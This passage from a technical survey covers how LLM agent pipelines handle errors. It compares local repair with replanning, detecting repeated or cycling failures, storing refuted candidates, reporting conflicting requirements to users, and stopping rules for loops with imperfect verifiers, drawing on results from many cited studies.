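*MobiAgent* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its robot succeeded at household tasks 40.0% of the time when it could only retry the current skill, and 65.0% when it could also replan. But its local recovery was much more limited, because a retry repeats the same skill and can't add steps, such as those needed to pick up a dropped object. Being able to add a few steps may matter more than replacing the rest of the plan.

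Computer agents have a similar problem. In *Beyond Global Replanning*, Yao, Luo and colleagues observe that existing systems for tasks that span several devices often retry the same strategy or reassign the subtask. They propose recovery at several levels instead.

*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest rule for moving from one level to the next. P3 writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects the result. Before writing either, P3 makes a plan that sets the algorithm, the library functions and the structure of the proof, including any lemmas (intermediate results) it will need.

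When Lean reports an error, P3 fixes it in place if the fix fits the plan. It returns to planning if the work needs an algorithm, a lemma or an invariant (a property that holds throughout the computation) missing from the plan.

To find the largest number in a list, for example, a program can compare the first number with the largest of the rest. The proof can follow the same steps, and a missing detail in one of them is a local error. The program can instead go through the list and store the largest number so far. Its proof then needs an extra lemma that covers every possible starting value. If the plan lacks that lemma, P3 should go back and reconsider the approach.

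P3 also limits local repair to six edits or eight different proof attempts per error, and returns to the plan sooner if the same error persists. Its instructions forbid switching to another algorithm without changing the plan, because the plan, the program and the proof would no longer match.

With Claude Opus 4.7, P3 solved 74.6% of the 189 tasks in the Verina benchmark. An agent without this procedure solved 68.8%, and one that wrote the program before planning the proof solved 68.3%. P3 abandoned its work and rewrote both program and proof in 8.5% of runs, compared with 28.5% and 24.9% for the other two, respectively.

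Most of that advantage seems to come from the first plan. Of P3's 141 successes, 131 kept their original plan, so returning to the planner can account for at most ten of them. Li and colleagues attributed only four of the 48 failures to an inadequate plan, while 26 came from timeouts or tool failures. They didn't test P3 without the rule for returning to the plan.

The same rule can work for a report. If an executor makes an arithmetic mistake in the cost per square metre, it can correct the mistake itself. But if it needs the floor area and the outline gives neither the number nor a source for it, the planner has to decide whether to add the floor area or drop the comparison.

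### When a new plan looks worse but works better

Revising a plan can make it easier to carry out even if it becomes less like one a person would write. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) found this with agents that perform tasks on live websites. The planner divided each task into subgoals, an executor tried to complete them, and a verifier model judged each one. After repeated failures, the planner had one chance to either continue from the last completed subgoal or write a new plan.

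Aghzal and colleagues compared the plans with human plans for 104 tasks. They tested plans in ordinary language and in PDDL, a formal language in which each step has stated conditions and effects.

| Measure | Ordinary language, before | Ordinary language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
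| Planner's steps with no human equivalent | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

After replanning, the plans matched the human plans less closely, but the executor completed a larger share of the subgoals and more of the tasks. The planner had seen the website, so it could choose steps that suited the pages it had found. This is a good reason to give a planner the results of execution as well as the failed plan.

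The fall in similarity may partly be an artifact of the experiment's design. The replanning prompt included an instruction to leave out completed steps if the model kept the old plan. Those steps could then count as missing in a comparison with the full human plan, which might explain much of the rise from 2.2% to 14.5%.

Part of the gain may also come from a second attempt, since the experiment had no version that retried the old plan. A weak executor limits the benefit of better plans. Even with human plans, the main model in the study completed only 36.4% of the tasks. It often clicked on things that had no effect or followed links that didn't exist.

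### Training a planner to write patches

Planners can also learn to make small corrections. In *Plans You Can Check*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to plan video edits. The plan is a timeline of clips, transitions and music, and the planner changes it by writing patches. After each patch, an ordinary program updates the timeline and checks it against a list of requirements, such as the total length and the clips that must appear. The planner gets up to three rounds.

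For training, three larger models proposed several patches for each faulty timeline. The verifier applied and scored each patch, giving credit for fixing requirements, preserving those already met and keeping the change local. Wang and colleagues trained the planner on the best patches, if they fixed at least one requirement and broke none. They then had the planner propose its own patches and trained it to prefer those that scored well.

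The table gives scores from 0 to 1, based mainly on how many requirements the final timeline met.

| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, one patch | 0.502 |
| Untrained, up to three rounds with verifier feedback | 0.592 |
| Untrained, verifier chooses the best of four patches each round | 0.700 |
| Trained to copy the larger models' own choices | 0.620 |
| Trained on the patches the verifier scored highest | 0.858 |
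| Trained further on its own patches | 0.924 |

Feedback alone helped the untrained planner only a little. Training on patches chosen by the verifier helped far more than copying the larger models' choices, with about a third as many examples. The final planner scored higher than GPT-5.4 and about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two of the models that had supplied its training patches. It used 1.76 patches per task, compared with 2.72 for the untrained version.

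The verifier that guided the training also produced these scores, so they may overstate the improvement. In a separate blind comparison of 150 pairs of videos, people preferred the final planner's video in 100 pairs and an earlier trained version's in 16. None of the tests compared patching a timeline with planning a new one.

Even without training a model, a pipeline can reject any patch to the plan that breaks a passing check, as Solvita does for programs.

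### Rerunning what depends on the change

After the planner changes the plan, the system has to determine which finished work to keep. It can use the dependency record to do this, and the record should also list any other artefacts each executor used.

1. Compare the old and new plans and list every line that the planner changed, added or removed. Give each line a fixed identifier so that moving it doesn't make it look new. Where possible, ask for a patch instead of a complete new outline. A planner that rewrites the whole outline may reword lines that were correct, and the system will then have trouble telling which changes matter.

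2. Mark every artefact that uses a changed line, then every artefact that uses one of those. For the building cost, this marks the five sections that use line 14. If section 1 summarised the conclusion of section 8, the system would mark it too, although section 1 never mentions the cost.

3. Work through the marked artefacts in order of dependence and make the smallest correction that will do. A section that only quotes the cost needs a patch. Section 6 needs a new calculation of the cost per square metre. Section 8 may need a new argument, because the building is now within its budget. If an artefact turns out to need no change, leave it alone and remove the mark from anything that depended only on it.

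4. Keep the unmarked artefacts exactly as they are. Copy the stored text instead of asking a model to reproduce it, since the model may change it. If the planner has removed a section from the outline, remove its text as well and check whether other sections refer to it.

5. Repeat the check that failed, then run every check on the artefacts that changed. Finally, check the finished product against the user's request, because the separate corrections may disagree with each other or break a limit on the whole report, such as its length.

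6. If a check that used to pass now fails, restore the previous version of both the plan and the text before trying another correction. Otherwise, save the new versions and update the dependency record, so that the next error report refers to the right ones.

Restoring a file cannot undo some actions. If an executor has already sent an email or booked a flight, the new plan has to start from that fact and include any step needed to correct it, such as a second email or a cancellation.

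## Detecting cycles and repeated failures

A system that restores the old version after a bad correction can still make the same bad correction in the next round. Recurrence is the return of an earlier failed output. At a fixed point, the loop returns the same failed output every time. In a cycle, it repeats a sequence of failed outputs, such as A, B, A, B. A loop can also fail without recurrence by producing a new error in each round.

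The system can detect a fixed point by comparing two successive outputs, but to detect a cycle it has to compare each output with all the earlier ones. If the errors are always new, it has to measure whether the outputs are improving.

### A cycle that no writer can end

Suppose a summary must include six facts, each fact takes 60 words to explain, and the limit is 300 words.

| Round | Draft | Facts included | Words | Error report |
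|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 360 | 60 words over the limit |
| 2 | B | 5 | 300 | One required fact is missing |
| 3 | A | 6 | 360 | 60 words over the limit |
| 4 | B | 5 | 300 | One required fact is missing |

Every error report is correct, and the writer follows each one. But explaining the six facts takes 360 words, which is over the limit, so no draft can pass both the length check and the check on explanations. More rounds or a better writer wouldn't help. Someone has to raise the word limit, drop a fact or accept 50-word explanations.

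The writer might leave out the sixth fact in round 2 and the third fact in round 4. The texts would then differ, but the errors would still alternate, so the system needs to compare errors as well as texts.

### How often failed loops repeat themselves

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues measured how often loops repeat when every error report is complete and correct. They gave 19 models three types of task, with 480 tasks of each type. Exact-length tasks set a word count and listed a few words or phrases the text had to keep. Lexical tasks required certain words, sometimes at a fixed position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

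After each draft, an ordinary program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. The model could revise up to eight times. The table shows task completion rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, four revisions | Exact length, eight revisions | Average of all three types, eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
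| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 77.0 | 96.2 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 | 41.1 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 17.4 |

The strongest models almost always succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about three of its 1,440 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 failed about 15. They still needed the loop, since few of their first drafts met the exact-length requirements.

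Among the other models, size was a poor predictor of performance. Llama 3.1 8B averaged slightly higher than the 70B version (75.8% against 72.6%). The quality of the first draft doesn't explain the differences either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%.

Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Jiang and colleagues counted a run as ending in a fixed point if its last three drafts were identical, and in a cycle if it finished with the same series of two to four drafts twice in a row. The table shows how the failed runs divided, in percent.

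| Pattern | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a fixed point | 55.4 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| Ended in a cycle | 13.6 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Other repetition | 15.8 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| No repetition | 15.2 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

Fixed points, where a draft repeats the one before, were four to nine times as common as cycles, so comparing consecutive drafts would catch most stuck loops. Smaller models produced most of these failures. On exact-length tasks, the 12 models with 32 billion parameters or fewer accounted for 4,622 of the 5,272 failed runs.

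Repetition also predicted later failure. Jiang and colleagues looked at 6,274 exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, and allowed for differences such as how far each draft was from its target. The odds of success in the remaining revisions were about 95% lower at the highest level of earlier repetition than with none. If a run without repetition had an even chance of success, a run at the highest level would have a chance of less than 5%. Repetition is therefore a useful sign that the loop needs a change, although this doesn't prove that it causes failure, because a hard task could lead to both.

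More rounds of revision alone rarely helped. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o similarly fixed most errors in Terraform programs either quickly or not at all.

The study tested text revision without a planner, using rules that a program could check exactly. The percentages may be quite different for a planner that revises an outline, whose error reports are less complete and whose changes affect several executors.

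### Why models repeat a failed answer

Some models hardly respond to the error report. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, its median change was zero.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that models also resist explanations of their mistakes. The study tested five models on nine question sets, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models could try again for up to ten rounds.

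Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After that, the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback. Better feedback helped. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer wrong.

For Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, failure to use clear and accurate feedback explained 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the question set. Another model sorted the errors by cause and agreed with human reviewers on 96% of a sample. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out, when they could have eliminated the wrong options one by one.

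Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained the problem. Different models got stuck on different questions, so when one gets stuck, passing the task to another seems worth trying, although the experiment didn't test this. The models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that newer ones may use feedback better, at least for text revision.

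A loop can also repeat because a model is looking for errors in work that has none. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked two small models to find and fix bugs in 800 C++ programs, some of which were correct. The models saw only the current program, with no tests, no description of what it should do and no record of earlier changes.

The models could rewrite the whole file or replace one passage at a time. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's passage replacements broke correct programs 29.3% of the time and repaired incorrect ones 6.2% of the time. With whole-file rewrites, the rates were 16.5% and 4.0%.

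These figures come from runs at temperature 0, where the same input should always produce the same output. If f is one round of repair and Cₙ is the program after n rounds, then Cₙ₊₁ = f(Cₙ), so once an earlier program recurs, the loop will repeat the same sequence of programs forever. A loop that includes earlier attempts in the prompt, or uses a higher temperature, can still escape, so a repeat there suggests that the loop is stuck but doesn't prove it.

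In one cycle, a program calculated the length of a piece of text as l − k + 1. The model explained that the length should be l − k + 1, then changed the formula to l − k. In the next round, it criticised the formula l − k + 1, which was no longer in the program, and then restored that formula. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a wrong one, so the final result depended on when the loop stopped.

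Replacing passages led to more and longer cycles than rewriting whole files. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas one replacement may require another to compensate. This is a drawback of local patches, although a verifier with good tests would have rejected many of these changes.

### Comparing outputs and error signatures

The simplest way to detect repetition is to compare each new output with every earlier one. An ordinary program can do this by comparing hashes, without calling a model.

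If an output hasn't changed, the system should first check whether the correction took effect. In the bug-fixing loops, a program could stay the same because the model reported no bug, replaced a passage with identical text, or tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the file. The last case requires only a corrected patch, not a new plan.

The system can detect a repeated error, even when it is worded differently, by comparing error signatures. A signature is a short label for a failure, such as the name of the failed check and its location.

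Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fat-Cat*, describe a system that uses error signatures to decide when to replan. A verifier called the Watcher checks each step of the plan. A failed step normally leads to a local correction, but the system replans when the last three signatures are the same:

eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ = eᵢ₋₂

This rule would catch a fixed point but not the six-fact cycle, where "too long" and "fact missing" alternate and neither occurs three times in a row. The paper's pseudocode instead counts earlier errors of the same type and replans when the count reaches three. If each failed check had its own type, that rule would catch the cycle in round 5, when the draft is too long for the third time. But the pseudocode has only two error types, one for steps that fail to run and one for results that fail a check, so three unrelated mistakes could also trigger a new plan.

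The evidence for the repeat rule is indirect. When Yang and colleagues removed the Watcher, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, and from 96.0% to 88.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. This removed all of the Watcher's checks at once, so we can't tell how much the repeat rule contributed.

Replanning after three failures of the same check can also interrupt a loop that is making progress. On exact-length tasks, a draft could fail the word-count check several times while getting closer to the target. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41.1% of these tasks within four revisions and 70.1% within eight, so a strict limit of three failures would have stopped many runs that later succeeded.

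The signature should therefore include the size of the error where the check can measure it. A draft that is 60 words too long three times in a row is stuck, but one that is 60, then 25, then eight words too long is improving. When every error is new, the system can still record the best result so far, such as the fewest failed checks, and change its approach if several rounds don't improve on it.

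### Keeping a store of refuted candidates

A store of refuted candidates is a list of answers or corrections that the verifier has already rejected. A program can use it to discard a repeated answer before the verifier checks it again.

*Feedback Friction* offers the most direct evidence for this. Raising the temperature a little each round made the answers more varied but hardly improved accuracy. The researchers then also had the model write 25 answers per round, discarded any that had already proved wrong, and chose one of the rest at random. This improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and other questions, but the models still fell short of the level they could have reached with the feedback. It also uses many more tokens.

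A simpler option is to list the rejected candidates in the prompt, but *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) found that models sometimes proposed them again anyway. An explicit instruction to avoid them reduced this substantially, and most of the reduction came from stating that they had been rejected. In Gumaan's experiment with much smaller models, an instruction not to repeat a failed tool call had no effect.

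A store can also keep the useful parts of a rejected answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes VerIbmc, which looks for loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a program goes through a loop and help prove the program correct. A verifier checks each proposed invariant and stores it as proved, disproved or undecided, and the next prompt includes all three groups.

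In one example, x starts at 1 and y can start at any value. While x is at most 10, the program sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The task is to prove that y ends up below 10. The model proposed that y = 0 and that either x = 1 or x + y = 11. The verifier rejected this because y need not start at 0.

VerIbmc then tested the two parts separately. It stored y = 0 as disproved and kept the other part, which was true. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0, which completes the proof. If the system had recorded only that the whole answer was rejected, it would have lost the part it needed.

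Pirzada and colleagues also tried adding the verifier's counterexamples to the prompt. This didn't help and often made results worse, especially for smaller models. They think this was because the counterexamples made the prompt longer, and the disproved store already contained the useful information in a shorter form.

With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, VerIbmc solved 431 of 499 problems. A simpler version, which used the stores only to avoid testing a candidate twice, solved 428. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full version solved 342 and the simpler one 307. But the full version also started with statements found without a language model and split each new proposal into parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the model its refuted candidates.

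*Enhancing Mathematical Problem Solving in LLMs through Execution-Driven Reasoning Augmentation* (2026) reports that a memory of past mistakes made a mathematics agent more accurate. It also argues that repeated mistakes become rarer as the memory grows. That argument depends on the model being less likely to produce a mistake that is in its memory, which the results of *Visible but Not Avoided* make doubtful.

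Each entry in the store should also give the condition under which an attempt failed. The memory prompt in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) requires this, because a bare statement that something doesn't work would rule it out everywhere. In the summary example, the entry for draft B should record that the draft failed because it had five facts when six were required. If the user later drops a fact, draft B may be what is needed, so the system should remove the entry.

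### Resetting the history

Keeping earlier drafts and error reports in the prompt may encourage a model to repeat itself. To test this, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* took runs in which the model had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the full history in the prompt and once with only the task, the current draft and the current error report. Both continuations had the same number of revisions left.

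The main test used exact-length tasks in which the first repeat occurred at the third revision or later. Removing the history increased how often the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rates rose by only 11 points for Llama (from nine of 83 runs to 18) and five points for GLM (from four of 120 runs to ten). The evidence for Llama's gain is borderline, because one of the two statistical tests didn't rule out chance.

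Keeping part of the history had an intermediate effect. In a smaller test with 60 repeated drafts from GLM-4 9B, the next draft was new 10.0% of the time with the full history, 51.7% with only the last draft and report, and 66.7% with no history. The final success rate was at most 5.0% in every version.

For three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, removing the history changed the share of new drafts by between −60.6 and +36.0 percentage points, depending on the model and task. One reason for this variation is that in some cases the model had already repeated its draft at the first revision. Removing the history then recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and in 199 of 209 such cases the model wrote the same text again. Excluding these cases turned a 31.7-point fall for Qwen3 14B on sentence-length tasks into a 13.0-point rise.

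A reset is therefore worth trying once, unless it would recreate a prompt that has just failed. In that case, the system can change something else, such as the model or the wording of the report. The system should keep the store of refuted candidates outside the prompt so that it can still recognise an old failure after a reset.

### Rechecking everything that passed before

Fixing a reported error can bring back an earlier one. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) found this problem in a system where a model writes regular expressions (patterns for matching text). The model sometimes returned an expression that failed on examples already in its prompt, so the system checks each new expression against every counterexample found so far.

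The verifier also needs to check both the length and the facts of the six-fact summary. If it rechecked only the length in round 2, it would accept draft B, which is within the limit but lacks a fact. Running both checks prevents this mistake but doesn't end the cycle.

A stricter rule, like the one in Solvita, rejects any patch that makes a passing check fail. The system would then keep draft A, because every way of shortening it to 300 words removes required material. This replaces the cycle with a fixed point, which is easier to detect but no closer to a solution.

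The stricter rule can also block a two-step correction if the first step breaks something that the second would restore. For example, renaming a variable in one place breaks a program until its other uses are renamed too. The system can avoid this by applying related changes together before running the checks.

### Reporting conflicting requirements to a person

Repetition alone doesn't prove that requirements conflict. Every lexical and compositional task in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* came with a human-written text that passed all its checks, yet the models failed in almost 6,900 runs. If the system reported a conflict every time a loop repeated, it would often ask people to relax requirements that another model could meet.

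Arithmetic can sometimes prove that requirements conflict. If six facts need 60 words each, they can't all fit within a limit below 360 words, and the planner can discover this before anyone writes a draft. A constraint solver can do the same for more complicated rules if someone can state them precisely. When neither method is possible, a useful clue is a pair of checks that each pass on some drafts but never on the same one.

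The source documents resolve some of these conflicts. If the building cost in section 3 alternates between 48 million and 84 million because the outline is still wrong, the planner can end the cycle by correcting line 14, without asking anyone.

The planner can also change a limit it set itself. If it allotted 300 words to the summary, it may be able to take another 60 from a different section. But if the user asked for both the limit and the six facts, the planner should report the conflict, as with the impossible travel requests, rather than decide which to give up.

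The report to the user should describe the conflict, the evidence for it and the choices. For the summary, it could read: "Six facts at 60 words each need 360 words, but the limit is 300. Should the summary be longer, leave out one fact, or explain each fact in about 50 words?" The system can attach drafts A and B so the user can see what each choice would mean.

None of these studies tested how well people resolve such conflicts, but in this example no further revision can succeed until someone changes a requirement. Once the user chooses, the system must update both the plan and the checks. If it changes only the plan, the verifier will keep rejecting the summary the user asked for.

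## Deciding when to stop if the checks can be wrong

A feedback loop usually ends when the verifier accepts the output or the system uses up its repair budget (the number of rounds, calls or tokens allowed for correction). Neither event shows that the output is right, because the verifier may have accepted a wrong output, or rejected a correct one that the executor then damaged. A builder therefore needs a way to estimate whether another round is likely to help.

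### How repair and damage add up over several rounds

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, modelled a loop in which both the verifier and the agent making the repairs can be wrong. Let Q be the share of artefacts that are valid, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. If every artefact goes through another round, a share 1 − β of the valid ones stay valid and a share α of the invalid ones become valid:

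Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. If the share of valid artefacts starts at 0.45, one round keeps 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and adds 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, for a total of 0.625. The next round raises the share to 0.713, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.8. If the share starts at 0.9, the same agent lowers it to 0.85 in one round, and further rounds lower it towards 0.8.

At the limit, repairs balance damage, so (1 − Q)α = Qβ. Solving for Q gives α ÷ (α + β), which is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 here. Another round helps on average only if the share of valid artefacts is below this limit.

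Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − α − β, or 0.5 in this example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) has a formula of the same form, in which the gap between accuracy and its ceiling shrinks by the same factor each round. Its predictions closely matched measured accuracy. With fixed rates like these, accuracy moves towards the limit in one direction, so it can't rise and then fall.

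Real repair rates can change between rounds. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the repair rate fell from about 0.42 in the first round to 0.03 in the fifth, probably because the easiest errors were fixed first. If the damage rate stayed at its initial 0.02, the limit would fall from about 95% to about 62%, so a loop that helped at first could later do slight harm.

### Measuring the two rates

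Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, reached the same threshold by treating self-correction as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The model is both the controller and the thing it controls. Their rule is to revise only when:

repair rate ÷ damage rate > accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

At 75% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times the damage rate, so even a damage rate of 0.5% requires a repair rate above 9.5%.

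Across seven models and three sets of reasoning problems, Liu and Meng found that self-correction lowered accuracy unless the damage rate was below about 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. When a prompt made GPT-4o mini first verify its answer, its damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% damage rate can't lower accuracy by more than two points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds.

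The prompt prevented damage but added almost no repairs. Liu and Meng suspect that a higher repair rate requires further training. *CyberCorrect* (2026) also describes self-correction as feedback control, and measures both a loop's final accuracy and how often it converges, overshoots or oscillates.

A net change in accuracy can combine many corrected answers with many spoiled ones. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave one small model's worked solutions to another on 500 arithmetic problems. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled ten, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates at which a model corrects and spoils answers depend on the models' roles, the prompt and the tasks, so a builder who changes any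 of these has to measure the rates again.

Reitich also reanalysed the GPT-4 test by Huang and colleagues, in which the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. The published totals fit eight spoiled answers and no corrections, but they also fit 17 spoiled answers and all nine wrong ones corrected. To measure how often repairs spoil right artefacts and correct wrong ones, a pipeline has to record whether each artefact was right before and after the repair. It also needs enough wrong first drafts for a useful estimate of the repair rate, and a hundred drafts from a pipeline that is right 95% of the time include only about five.

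### When acceptance rises and validity falls

A working loop normally can't observe validity, only the verifier's verdicts. Wu and colleagues describe the verifier with two more rates. The false acceptance rate, ρ₀, is the chance that it accepts an invalid artefact, and the false rejection rate, ρ₁, is the chance that it rejects a valid one. The share it accepts is then:

A = Q(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − Q)ρ₀

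Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of invalid artefacts (ρ₀ = 0.2) and rejects 10% of valid ones (ρ₁ = 0.1). If 90% of the artefacts are valid, it accepts 81% + 2% = 83% of all artefacts. If a round of repair lowers validity to 85%, acceptance falls to 79.5%. As long as the two error rates stay fixed and the verifier does better than chance, acceptance and validity move in the same direction.

The acceptance rate and the share of valid artefacts can move in opposite directions if repair makes the remaining errors harder to detect. If the false acceptance rate rises to 0.6 in the same round, the verifier accepts 85.5% of the artefacts, made up of 76.5% that are valid and 9% that are invalid. Acceptance has then risen by 2.5 percentage points despite a five-point fall in validity.

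In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the verifier rejected a correct answer and then accepted a wrong one. The problem involved a charge for every ten minutes, and the model worked out 15 charges totaling $75, which was right. The verifier accepted this answer in only four of eight checks, so the answer went back for repair. The researchers had changed the repairing model's copy of the problem to read "every 17 minutes", so that model rewrote the answer as $40. The verifier, which had the original problem, accepted the $40 answer in six of eight checks.

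Most loops limit such damage because they repair only what the verifier rejects. A valid artefact is then at risk only if the verifier rejects it and the repair also damages it, while an invalid one can improve only if the verifier catches it:

Q′ = Q(1 − ρ₁β) + (1 − Q)(1 − ρ₀)α

With the original error rates and 90% of artefacts valid before repair, this gives a valid share of 0.891 + 0.032 = 0.923 afterwards. Repairing every artefact would have lowered the share to 0.85. Even an imperfect verifier can make a harmful repair step useful, provided that the system repairs only the artefacts the verifier rejects.

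### A rule for stopping

Wu and colleagues' stopping rule estimates the chance that the current artefact is valid, then compares it with α ÷ (α + β). The rule starts from the usual share of valid first drafts and updates the estimate after each set of verifier votes, accounting for how often the verifier is wrong.

The main test used 500 school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 3B, with eight votes per round. About 70% of first answers were valid. The measured rates were 0.32 for repair, 0.79 for damage, 0.36 for false acceptance and 0.18 for false rejection. The limit is therefore 0.29, meaning that a repair is justified only when the answer has less than a 29% chance of being valid. By Bayes' rule, an answer with four of eight votes has about a 27% chance, just low enough for a repair. With five votes, the chance is about 75%, so the loop should stop.

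The damage rate was so high because this was a stress test in which the repairing model received a copy of the problem with altered numbers or conditions, while the verifier and the final marking used the original. Something similar would happen in the eight-section report if an executor revised its text to match the wrong figure in the outline. In the favourable setting, the repairing model had the correct problem. The table shows the share of valid final answers in both settings.

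| Rule | Stress test | Average repairs in stress test | Favourable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.700 | 0 | 0.740 |
| Five repairs for every answer | 0.116 | 5 | 0.875 |
| Stop at a majority of votes | 0.690 | 0.92 | – |
| Stop at seven of eight votes | 0.562 | 1.92 | – |
| Stopping rule with estimated rates | 0.722 | 0.72 | 0.845 |
| Stopping rule with true rates | 0.694 | 0.89 | 0.850 |

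Wu and colleagues emphasise the new rule's 60.6-point lead over five forced repairs, but forced repair also rewrites answers that the verifier has accepted, which few real loops do. Stopping at a simple majority avoided nearly all of the damage from forced repair, and the new rule scored only 3.2 points higher than that. The new rule beat no repair by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

The rule also did slightly better with estimated rates than with the true ones, so some of its success was probably luck. The estimated false acceptance rate was too low, which seems to have led to fewer repairs in a setting where most repairs did harm.

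All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might detect that a problem had changed. In the favourable setting, five repairs per answer did better than any of the stopping rules, but a fixed number of rounds can be the worst choice in another setting.

Forced repair is unsafe even with a better verifier. Wu and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with a specialised verifier whose two error rates totalled only about 0.2. Five forced repairs still lowered validity from 0.727 to 0.097, because the verdicts didn't affect which answers the model rewrote.

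The rule also considers only the next round and assumes that rates stay fairly stable. In another test, a length limit cut the first drafts short, and two repairs raised validity from 0.45 to 0.87. The test then introduced altered problems from the third round on, and validity fell to 0.12 by the sixth. The stopping rule ended at 0.693, well below the peak, because rates measured in the first round could not predict the change.

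### Keeping the best version so far

The stopping rule depends on a verifier that can tell valid work from invalid work. Llama 3 8B could barely do this, accepting 39% of valid answers and 36% of invalid ones. The calibration method estimated its false rejection rate at 8% when the true rate was 61%, so the rule treated rejections as strong evidence of an error and allowed repairs to continue. As they did, validity fell from 0.803 to 0.223.

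For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a keep-best fallback. The system stores the first version and replaces it only if a later one receives at least five more of the eight votes than the stored version did. It then delivers the stored version instead of the latest. A first version with four or more votes can't be replaced, since a later one would need at least nine votes.

With Llama, the fallback kept validity at 0.793. Without the five-vote margin, validity was 45 points lower, because small differences in votes were mostly noise. In the main stress test, the fallback reached 0.742, higher than both no repair and the stopping rule. Because the fallback is cautious, it gains less when repair works well. In the favourable setting it reached 0.810, compared with 0.875 for five repairs. It also saves no compute if the system runs all five repairs, since each of the six versions needs eight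 checks.

*LLMRefine* (2023) compared similar choices for translation, long answers and summaries. Always accepting the revision reached its best score within one or two rounds, but the score then fluctuated. Accepting only revisions that scored higher allowed improvement over more rounds. The best method overall was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version early so the search doesn't get stuck.

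The simplest way to use keep-best for a report is to store every version of a section with its check results. If a model judges the last revision only marginally better, the earlier version may be safer to deliver. A program that compares a figure with its source returns the same result every time, so running it eight times adds no information. Its error rates must be measured on examples that someone has marked by hand.

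### How many rounds to allow

Many builders set a limit of three or five repairs. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested such limits in *Is Three the Magic Number?* on five programming systems, one of them in two versions. They ran each with three inexpensive models and allowed up to ten repairs. The previous experiments forced repairs, but these systems repaired only programs that had failed a check.

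The table shows how much each repair raised the completion rate relative to the round before, averaged over the models. The last column is a rough estimate from compounding those increases.

| System and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Share of ten-repair gain after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
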